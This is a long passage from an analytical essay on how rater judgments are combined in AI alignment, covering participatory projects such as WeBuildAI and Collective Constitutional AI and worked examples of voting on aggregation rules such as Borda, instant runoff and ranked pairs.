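The participants thus had the power to judge, but the researchers picked the Borda rule. They chose it because it is simple and because some of them had shown in earlier work that it copes well with noisy estimates of people's preferences. They then asked participants what they thought of it, first at an early workshop where five people discussed a short description of the rule, and later by putting the same questions to other participants in interviews. *WeBuildAI* reports that five participants liked the fact that every organisation received a score, and four saw the method as democratic. Three had trouble thinking of any alternative. One of them said, "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be," and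 accepted Borda for that reason. Because the researchers presented only one rule, the participants' consent to it was weaker than a choice among several.

They did decide one part of the rule, which was how many votes each group should have. All but one thought that this should depend on a group's role. The researchers averaged their proposals and split each group's votes evenly among its members' models:

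| Group | Votes out of 100 | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity employees | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

An employee therefore had more than eight times as many votes as a donor. Of the 15 participants, 14, including most donors, put donors last or tied for last, reasoning that donors have no further role once the food leaves their doors. Employees came first because they run the operation and know most about it. The participants preferred a rule that is not anonymous, although much of the theory assumes that a fair rule must treat all voters alike.

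The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the employees' decisions to 42 under the algorithm. The share of donations going to the half of the organisations that received least rose from about 5% to about 20%. The median trip also fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

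These results compare the algorithm with busy employees who tended to remember the same few recipients. They don't show how much of the improvement came from public participation, how much from the Borda rule, and how much from using any consistent formula. Measuring the effect of the choice of rule would require running the same 23 models under a different rule.

Taking part also changed what people thought of each other. An employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many didn't. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

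### When the same rule decides thousands of cases

An algorithm of this kind applies the same rule to every decision, and *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) warns that a fixed rule may repeatedly side with some viewpoints and override others. Suppose people with 60 of the 100 votes always want the food to go to the nearer recipient, and people with the other 40 always want it to go to the poorer one. With two possible recipients, Borda is the same as simple majority, so the nearer one wins every time. The smaller group gets its way only when the nearer recipient is also the poorer one.

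That paper studies a method that merges the individual models into a single model, which makes all the decisions, instead of letting them vote. If the merged model gave 60% of its weight to distance and 40% to poverty, a much poorer recipient could win when it was only slightly further away. The smaller camp, which prioritizes poverty, would then win the cases that matter most to it. The choice between voting and merging therefore also affects who gets what, and someone has to make it before anyone chooses between Borda and other voting rules.

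*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) extends the idea of *WeBuildAI* to AI systems built from models that many people contribute. It suggests that the contributed models could rank options and combine their rankings by Borda, perhaps with more votes for people who contributed more. The researchers only suggest this; they assembled and ran their own systems centrally, and they stress that their work does not implement collective governance.

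### Choosing the jury

In other proposals, the developer decides how many votes each group gets, which can strongly influence the result. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses examples labelled by people from different groups to train a system to predict how each of these people would label a new example. A developer then decides how many seats on an imaginary jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws juries with this makeup, predicts every juror's verdict, averages the verdicts within each jury and takes the median of the averages.

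Suppose the jury has twelve seats and rates how insulting a comment is from 0 to 4. If women would give the comment a 3 and men a 1, a jury of six women and six men gives it a 2, and a jury of nine women and three men gives it a 2.5. A website that removes comments rated above 2.25 would keep this one under the first jury and remove it under the second.

The people who labelled the examples have the power to judge, although the system uses predictions of their opinions on comments they have never seen. The developer sets the composition of the jury, and the researchers chose to combine the opinions by taking a median of averages. Unlike pooling everyone's labels, this forces the developer to state whose views count and by how much, but the raters have no say in that decision.

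### Choosing a principle without knowing who benefits

In one set of experiments, participants did choose something close to an aggregation rule. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a fair society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Over five studies, 2,508 participants chose between two principles for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. One was to give priority to the worst-off, and the other was to maximise the group's total gain.

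Participants who didn't know their own position chose the worst-off principle more often than those who did. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it would affect them.

These two principles correspond to a very negative $\alpha$ and to $\alpha = 0$ in Park and colleagues' formula for combining raters' rewards. The experiments therefore suggest that people can make such a choice if it is put in terms they understand, and that what they choose depends on when they choose. Barberà and Jackson's voters set a threshold before the issues arise, which puts them in a similar position to people behind the veil. But in the experiments, the researchers wrote both principles, so the participants had no control over which ones were offered. The principles were also about how to share out an assistant's help, not how to combine raters' conflicting opinions of a chatbot's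 answers.

### A constitution written by the public

The best-documented exercise with a language model took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write an AI constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to represent the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race using the company's data. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data.

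The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. One of the removed statements was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

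To decide which statements went into the constitution, the researchers used *group-aware consensus*. Software first sorts the participants into groups that tend to vote alike. A statement's score is then the product of the approval rates in all the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

In this exercise the software found two groups, one almost twice the size of the other. Suppose for simplicity that it is exactly twice the size, and compare two statements:

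| Statement | Approval in larger group | Approval in smaller group | Approval overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 65% | 88% | 0.65 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

More people approve of X, but Y has the higher score because both groups like it. The lowest-scoring item in the actual constitution had a score of 0.723, so Y would have been included and X would not.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, since it lets a smaller group block a statement that most people support. But it protects only the groups the software finds. If 5% of participants object strongly to a statement but otherwise vote like everybody else, the software won't place them in a separate group, and their objection will hardly lower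 the score.

The number of groups can also change which statements do best. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group approve one statement, and these figures are reversed for another. Both statements score 0.76, the product of the two rates. If the software splits the larger group into two halves with identical opinions, that group's approval rate is counted twice in the product. The scores become 0.72 and 0.61, although nobody changes a vote. Near-copies of a candidate have a similar effect under Borda.

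Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. They write that no "true" cut-off existed, and that they could have kept every statement and given the popular ones more influence in training. They also merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to the model. The public supplied the judgments and most of the statements, but the researchers chose the rule, group-aware consensus, without asking the participants whether they wanted a different one.

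### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, on a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but gave Anthropic's version a 22-point lead for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. That difference was only just statistically significant.

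Some differences in behaviour seem to follow from the constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political opinions, the public model declined to answer more often, which may be why its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole political spectrum. Its constitution came from a representative sample, but that sample had asked for impartiality, which probably made the model's stated opinions less representative.

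Huang and colleagues couldn't measure directly whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely models trained this way follow particular principles. The constitution also didn't specify what to do when two principles conflict, so the model had to make those trade-offs. Someone who votes for both honesty and kindness has no control over which one the model favors when an honest answer is unkind.

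Anthropic also decided what to do with the result. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights, to their constitution.

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people to judge responses to contested prompts. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document in response. OpenAI decided how to combine the participants' judgments and which disagreements to act on.

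### Letting raters choose how to answer

Conitzer and colleagues suggest a smaller transfer of power, in which developers let each rater choose a format for feedback. Developers usually tell raters to compare two responses. Under this proposal, one rater might rank all the responses, another might approve or disapprove of each, and a third might write comments that a language model turns into preferences. Conitzer and colleagues want a format to be natural for the rater, informative about the rater's values and usable in training, but raters are well placed to judge only whether it feels natural.

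Choosing a feedback format can amount to choosing part of the voting rule. Four of the nineteen raters rank the responses b a c d. In a Borda count, response b gets three points from each of them and response a gets two. If one of them can instead submit a list of the responses she approves of, and lists only b, response a may get nothing from her. To combine her list with other people's rankings, someone has to decide how many points an approval is worth. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to convert every kind of feedback into numerical ratings, so whoever trains that model would make this decision.

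They also describe more democratic ways to choose the raters. People affected by an AI system could elect representatives to give feedback for them, or pass their right to give feedback to someone they trust, who could pass it on again.

### Has anyone let raters vote on the rule?

A vote on the aggregation rule is becoming easier to arrange. *Differential Voting* (2026) provides separate training objectives for several voting rules, including Copeland and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. A developer could train a reward model under each rule and show raters how the results differ. However, the paper presents the rule as a design choice, which a designer would normally make.

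In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) come closer to proposing such a vote. They list the decisions in developing an AI system that the people it affects could help make, from whether to build it to what data and training objectives to use. They argue that how much weight each group's preferences get in each decision should also be decided democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers, because developers could otherwise use technical arguments to override the public. They don't design or test a procedure for setting these weights.

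A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no exercise in which participants voted on the aggregation rule, and none that measured their preferences among several rules. The search didn't cover news reports or company announcements, so it may have missed examples. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) addresses the same choice but selects the rule by a consistency criterion, not a vote. The closest precedents are therefore the votes per group in *WeBuildAI* and the choice between two principles behind the veil of ignorance.

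### Legitimacy and trust

The main argument for handing over the choice is that people have more reason to accept a decision they helped make. Lee and colleagues base *WeBuildAI* on research finding that participation makes a governing institution more legitimate and increases trust in its services. Conitzer and colleagues expect input from a wider range of people to make an AI system fairer and win it broader support. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

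The same argument applies to the rule. If two groups of raters disagree and the developer happens to use a rule that lets one group win, the other can reasonably call the advantage arbitrary. It would have less reason to complain if it had agreed to the rule beforehand.

Bachmann and colleagues add a point about consent. Many people already help build AI systems without realising it, for example by solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They typically get no pay or recognition and have no influence over how the system works.

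There is some evidence that participation increases trust. All the participants in *WeBuildAI* said that the charity's openness to different groups improved their trust in it and in the algorithm. But they were a small group of volunteers who spent hours with friendly researchers. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people who built it. He didn't choose the Borda rule, so choosing it can't explain his trust. A company with millions of users couldn't build trust this way, and nobody has tested whether a vote on the rule would work instead.

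### Openness and manipulation

People can vote on a rule only if the developer tells them what the candidate rules are, so a vote would force the kind of disclosure that Mishra recommends. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a similar case for written constitutions, which the public can read and debate more easily than the separate judgments of thousands of raters.

Disclosing the rule also makes it easier to cheat, for example by exaggerating a rating that will go into an average. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to misreport if they don't know the rule or how others will answer, but they don't think developers can depend on this ignorance. They compare depending on it to protecting a computer by keeping its design secret. Announcing a rule that is hard to manipulate may be better than relying on secrecy.

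Votes about the rule are open to the same tricks. *WeBuildAI* averaged the participants' proposals for the number of votes per group. With fifteen proposals, someone who wanted the employees to have 40% of the votes could have written 100% and raised the average by four percentage points. She would have gained much less by exaggerating if the median had been used. In an online vote, one person may also open several accounts, which is much less of a problem when a charity knows all the participants by name.

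### Who takes part

Volunteers seldom represent everyone a system affects. Almost all the participants in *WeBuildAI* were white, and all those who reported their education had at least attended college. The people who eat the donated food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these recipients knew too little about how the charity worked. Food pantry employees spoke for them. *Collective Constitutional AI* had a much better sample, but it included only Americans who had already heard of generative AI. People in many other countries use the same models.

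Bachmann and colleagues accept that identifying and empowering marginalised groups takes institutional work beyond their formal framework. Conitzer and colleagues point to methods for selecting citizens' assemblies that mirror a population. Poor representation is also a weak reason to leave the choice with developers, because a small group of employees at one company represents the public even less well.

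Keeping people involved may be harder than recruiting them. Eight of the 23 participants in *WeBuildAI* dropped out because their jobs or schedules changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without visible results can wear people out. This is a particular risk for votes on aggregation rules, because most people would never notice whether a chatbot was trained with Borda or Copeland. If only a few enthusiasts vote, the result may be no more legitimate than the developer's own choice.

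### Questions that a vote may not be able to settle

Mishra raises a different objection, based on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about decisions that are partly private. Suppose a chatbot can be blunt with Ann only, with Ben only or with neither. Ann dislikes bluntness but thinks it would be even worse for Ben, so she ranks the options neither, Ann, Ben. Ben enjoys it but thinks Ann needs it more, so he ranks them Ann, Ben, neither.

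How the chatbot talks to Ann seems to be her own business. She prefers "neither" to "Ann", so the group shouldn't choose "Ann". Likewise, Ben prefers "Ben" to "neither", so the group shouldn't choose "neither". That leaves "Ben", but both of them prefer "Ann" to "Ben". Every option either overrides someone's private choice or goes against a unanimous preference. Sen proved that no rule that protects the private choices of at least two people can avoid this for every combination of preferences.

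Mishra concludes that developers should build models for particular groups of users rather than align one model with everybody. Ann and Ben are in conflict only because each cares how the chatbot talks to the other. If they cared only about their own conversations, the developer could let each choose a setting, without a vote. But personal settings can't replace all common rules, since some judgments, as Dai and Fleisig noted, have to apply to all users.

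### Expertise and the menu

Few people know what a voting rule is or how it affects a reward model. Bachmann and colleagues concede that many of the people affected by an AI system aren't experts. They suggest that these people could deliberate before deciding, or let informed organisations represent them. The public may also have clear views about results, such as whether a system is biased, even if they don't understand the technical details.

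*WeBuildAI* partly supports this. None of the participants had a background in programming, yet most of those who finished built a model that they felt represented them, and they had definite opinions about how many votes each group should have. They had much less to say about the alternatives to Borda. People who know of only one rule need someone else to supply the options, so in a vote on the rule, experts would control the list of options unless voters could add rules of their own. Polis already lets participants add statements to the list they are voting on, and a developer could allow the same for rules if someone helped participants turn their ideas into rules that a computer can apply.

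## What happens when raters vote on the aggregation rule

Even a list of three familiar rules gives its author a lot of power. A small profile that Conitzer and colleagues use to compare voting methods shows how. They don't ask what would happen if the same people voted on the methods, so the rest of this example is derived from their numbers and isn't a result of theirs. Suppose the voters are 23 raters judging three responses to one prompt:

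| Number of raters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda rule chooses C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A.

*Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first places. With three responses, this is the same as plurality with runoff. C has only six first places, so it is eliminated, and A then beats B 12 to 11.

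*Ranked pairs* starts from the majority contests, which form a cycle here. C beats A 15 to 8, B beats C 13 to 10, and A beats B 12 to 11. The rule accepts these results from largest margin to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It therefore skips A's win over B and chooses B.

Raters could also vote on the rules, and we assume that they rank each rule by the response it would give them. If all three rules are on the ballot, each rule chooses itself when it is used to count the votes, for the same reason as in the example with nineteen voters, so the vote can't settle which rule to use until somebody decides how to count it.

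A developer that pools comparisons in the usual way already uses something close to Borda. If it also counted this vote by Borda, it could truthfully announce that the raters had confirmed its method, by 25 points to 24, even though 13 of the 23 raters prefer ranked pairs to Borda. Two of the nine raters who like ranked pairs best could reverse the result by falsely ranking Borda last, which would cut Borda's score to 23.

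With only two rules on the ballot, all three methods reduce to simple majority, so nobody has to argue about the count:

| Rules on the ballot | Result | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and instant runoff | Borda wins 15 to 8 | C |
| Ranked pairs and Borda | Ranked pairs wins 13 to 10 | B |
| Instant runoff and ranked pairs | Instant runoff wins 12 to 11 | A |

Each rule wins one of these votes and loses another, so whoever decides which rule to leave off the ballot can choose the response without changing any votes.

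Adding rules works too. Plurality also chooses B here, with nine first places. Adding it to the other three rules stops Borda from choosing itself, however the raters break ties. In a Borda count of the four rules, Borda gets 35 points, while plurality and ranked pairs get 71 in total, so at least one of them has 36 or more and beats Borda.

Adding antiplurality, which chooses C, to the ballot can have the opposite effect. Borda loses to ranked pairs when they are the only two options. But if every rater ranks antiplurality directly below Borda, Borda wins a Borda count with 33 points to ranked pairs' 26.

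A brief search of preprints and the web found no published work that applies self-selectivity or self-stability to AI alignment. The link between those theorems and AI training is therefore an inference that depends on whether the theorems' assumptions hold in training.

### Would raters know what they were voting for?

Koray's voters know what each rule would choose, but raters in an ordinary training project don't, because each sees only a few pairs of responses and nobody else's answers. Small errors would matter in the example above. If one of the raters who rank A B C swapped A and B, instant runoff would also choose B, so choosing between it and ranked pairs would make no difference.

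Showing raters a model trained under each rule would help, but the developer would also choose the demonstration prompts, and whether the rules produce different results may depend on the prompt.

The way a developer collects feedback can also keep a rule off the ballot. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only the share of people who prefer one response to another, which is enough for Borda and ranked pairs but not for instant runoff. Suppose that 8 raters rank the responses A B C, 5 rank them B C A, 4 C A B and 6 C B A. Every head-to-head result is the same as before, but instant runoff now removes B first and chooses C by 15 to 8. A developer who has only pooled comparisons can't tell these two groups of raters apart, so it can't offer instant runoff as an option.

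Koray also assumes that voters care only about results. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) object to this assumption in social choice generally, with RLHF as one of their cases. They distinguish standards that concern only the outcome, standards that concern only the rule, such as a demand that it be easy to compute, and standards that mix the two. In their view, feedback that only ranks fixed options may miss what people care about.

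A few raters with such concerns could change the vote. If two of the 13 who prefer B to C supported Borda anyway because they found it easier to explain, Borda would beat ranked pairs by 12 to 11. It would then beat both its rivals, and there would no longer be a cycle.

### One rule for many prompts

A developer who adopts an aggregation rule applies it to a huge number of prompts, most of which nobody has written yet. This makes raters more like Barberà and Jackson's voters, who choose a threshold before they know the issues. It also makes Koray's test look too strict, because a rule that would reject itself on one prompt may serve the same raters well on thousands of others.

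Uncertainty can remove the cycle altogether. Suppose that every future prompt divides the raters in the same proportions as above, but that each rater is equally likely to end up in any of the 23 places. All raters then face the same odds:

| Rule | Chance of getting one's 1st choice | 2nd choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 6/23 | 13/23 | 4/23 |
| Ranked pairs | 9/23 | 6/23 | 8/23 |
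| Instant runoff | 8/23 | 4/23 | 11/23 |

Nobody would vote for instant runoff, because ranked pairs offers a better chance of a first choice and a smaller risk of a last choice. The choice between the other two depends on how much a rater values a second choice. If a first choice is worth 1, a last choice 0 and a second choice $v$, Borda is better when

$$6 + 13v > 9 + 6v,$$

which means when $v$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Raters who agree on $v$ will agree on the rule. If they disagree, they have only two serious options, and a majority vote between two options can't produce a cycle.

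Real raters aren't this interchangeable. People whose religion or politics puts them in the minority on one prompt will often be in the minority on related prompts, and they may know it. If all 23 raters kept their places on every prompt, the original cycle would return. Real projects presumably fall between these extremes. A developer could find out where a project falls by checking how often the same raters disagree with each other across prompts.

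### Responses that are nearly the same

Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often find and merge exact copies of a response, but that the near-copies a language model produces are harder to deal with.

Rewording one response can end the dispute among the 23 raters. Suppose the model produces B′, a slightly better version of B. Every rater ranks B′ directly above B, except one of the four who rank A B C, who ranks it above A as well. B′ beats A by 12 to 11, C by 13 to 10 and B by 23 to 0. It is a Condorcet winner, so ranked pairs chooses it. Instant runoff and Borda also choose it, Borda by 48 points to 35 for C. All three rules now give the same response, so the raters gain nothing by choosing between them.

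The raters' disagreement about rules therefore depends partly on which responses the language model produced. This is another reason not to have raters vote on the rule using only one prompt. Whoever selects the responses also has some of the same power as the person who draws up the list of rules.

### Rankings that the reward model can't represent

The theorems assume that once a group adopts a rule, it gets the alternative the rule chooses, but a reward model may be unable to produce that alternative.

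Suppose the reward model scores responses by a single feature, such as caution, and C lies halfway between A and B. If more caution always raises the score, or always lowers it, C comes second. Fitting this model to the 23 raters' comparisons in the usual way puts B first, so raters who had voted for Borda to get C would get B instead.

Such a model isn't neutral. If every rater swapped B and C in their rankings, a neutral rule would change its choice from B to C, but this reward model still couldn't put C first. Ge and colleagues proved that a restricted model can reverse even a unanimous preference. Koray's theorem is about neutral and unanimous rules, so it doesn't apply directly to a fitted reward model. Raters get no extra protection from this, because a method outside the theorem can still lose when they use it to choose among methods.

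Real reward models use far more than one feature, so the failure may be much rarer than in this example. A developer could test for it before the vote by training a reward model under each candidate rule and checking whether the model's top response is the one the rule chooses.

### Barring some rules in advance

A developer or a public body could guarantee some properties, whatever the vote decides, by setting minimum standards for the rules on the ballot. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proves that if every rule on a list respects unanimous preferences, so does any method that uses the rankings to pick one of those rules. The same holds for always choosing the Condorcet winner when there is one.

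But a standard can also decide the vote. Koray and Slinko's restriction to efficient alternatives excludes none of the three rules here, since A, B and C are each some rater's favourite. Other reasonable standards each exclude one rule and so produce a different winner:

- Near-copies should not affect the result. This excludes Borda, and instant runoff then beats ranked pairs.
- Extra support should never hurt a response. This excludes instant runoff, and ranked pairs then beats Borda.
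- Raters should find the rule easy to follow. This might exclude ranked pairs, and Borda then beats instant runoff.

Anyone who already knows the rankings could pick the standard that leads to the response they want and defend it on principle. It would be safer to set the standards before collecting any judgments, and to let someone other than the developer write them.

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* uses a calculation instead of a vote to choose the rule. It randomly divides the raters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both groups and measures how much the two resulting rankings disagree. After many such divisions, it selects the rule with the least average disagreement. One motive is to stop a powerful person from switching rules for their own benefit.

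The researchers tested this on 25 US city elections held under instant runoff. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both groups in every division they tried, but it wasn't always the same rule. In some elections, instant runoff was the least consistent rule.

The calculation needs no vote, but someone still has to list the acceptable rules and decide that consistency is the right goal. A rule could be very consistent because it follows the same majority every time. Also, if some raters move a response up their rankings, the calculation may switch to a different rule, which may place that response lower than before.

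### A separate, harder rule for changing the method

Barberà and Jackson's two-rule constitutions suggest requiring more than a simple majority to replace the aggregation rule. Their theorems concern yes-or-no decisions, so they don't cover a choice among Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs. The 23 raters' votes still show what a higher threshold would do:

| Votes needed to change the rule | Rules that would stay once in place |
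|---|---|
| 12 | None |
| 13 | Ranked pairs |
| 14 or 15 | Ranked pairs and Borda |
| 16 or more | All three |

If changing the rule takes 12 of the 23 raters' votes, the raters can replace Borda with ranked pairs, ranked pairs with instant runoff, and instant runoff with Borda, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. Requiring 16 votes makes such a cycle among three rules impossible, whatever the raters prefer. The three changes would then need 48 votes in total, but each rater can support at most two of them, for a maximum of 46 votes.

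By the same argument, a list of $k$ rules requires a threshold above $(k-1)/k$ of the votes, which means more than 90% for ten rules. A long list therefore requires near-unanimity, unless the raters' preferences happen to rule out cycles.

A high threshold for change protects whichever rule comes first, and in AI training the developer normally picks that rule. If the developer starts with Borda and requires 16 votes for a change, Borda stays even though 13 raters prefer ranked pairs. One remedy would be to let the first rule expire after a trial period and choose its successor by an open vote, but that vote also needs a list of candidate rules and a method of counting.

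Somebody also has to decide who may vote on changes. A company may hire different raters for its next model, and they may not feel bound by a rule their predecessors protected. If the threshold is only company policy, the company can drop it, so raters would need a contract, a regulator or some other outside check to enforce it.

### Random choice of a rater

Rules that return lotteries are more practical for language models than for most elections. A model already picks its responses at random, according to probabilities that training changes, so it can give different answers to the same prompt, whereas an election for mayor has to put one person in office. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answers may even be fairer on controversial questions, because any single answer will leave something out.

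The table compares three lotteries for the 23 raters. The first two rows assume ordinary RLHF with three responses that were equally likely before training. As before, $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Ordinary RLHF, $\beta = 20$ | 0.2% | 24% | 76% |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 35% | 39% | 26% |
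| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |

Uniform random dictatorship is the only rule that reproduces itself under Hermida-Rivera's conditions. It suits AI training better than it suits a one-off decision, because a model can in effect draw a new rater for every answer.

The method requires knowing which responses different raters would like best, even among responses they have never seen. Halpern and colleagues report some progress on this. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how common each type of preference is, but one is not. Random dictatorship needs only these proportions, so it doesn't require a full model of each rater.

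The main danger of drawing a rater's preference at random is that rare preferences can determine the answer. A response that one rater in a hundred prefers and the other 99 consider harmful would appear about 10,000 times in a million answers to that prompt. A developer would probably want to bar such responses before the draw. Someone must then decide what counts as harmful and whose preferences to include.

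A *maximal lottery* avoids this danger because it never picks a response that loses to every other by 99 to 1. Nash learning from human feedback aims for a maximal lottery when the list of responses is fixed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries as a replacement for ordinary RLHF.

Maximal lotteries also have weaknesses. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response don't affect these lotteries, but that near-copies can, however small the difference. For example, the rewording B′ raises the combined probability of the two versions of B from 64% to 100%, because one rater changed sides.

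A maximal lottery doesn't protect against control of the list of rules either. If the raters use it to choose between Borda and instant runoff, Borda is certain to win, but if the choice is between Borda and ranked pairs, ranked pairs is certain to win. Random dictatorship would choose Borda over instant runoff with probability 15/23, so leaving out a rule still changes the odds, but it doesn't give the majority complete control when only two rules are on the ballot.

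These methods are also less established than ordinary RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists maximal lotteries and Nash learning among the alternatives that make the aggregation rule more explicit, and cautions that some of this work is still in preprint.

### Several models for several groups

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about AI might split into groups. A developer could form the groups beforehand, for example by country, or collect the judgments first and then group people who gave similar answers. Dissatisfied users could also pool their money and build their own system.

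With three models, each of the 23 raters could have the response they like best. Everyone in a group would agree on the first choice, so every unanimous rule would give the same result and the group wouldn't need to vote on which one to use.

Choosing two models makes the dispute milder but doesn't end it. Instant runoff ranks A and B highest, which would give 17 raters their first choice and 6 their second. Borda and ranked pairs both rank B and C highest, which would give 15 raters their first choice and 8 their second. Either way, no rater gets their last choice, as long as each can pick whichever of the two models they prefer.

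Real groups won't be unanimous on every prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pluralistic methods change who is in the electorate but don't by themselves fix the aggregation rule's flaws. If a developer divides raters by country, each country could contain the same cycle as the original 23. Each country would then need its own rule and a way to choose it.

Whoever draws the boundaries also affects the result, as with electoral districts. Letting users choose their own model limits this power, but Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Conitzer and colleagues add that some institutions, such as a national government whose AI affects all citizens, need a single system, and that separate systems with different goals may conflict.

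Separate models also don't help with judgments that have to apply to all users, and somebody must decide which judgments those are before anyone can divide the raters.
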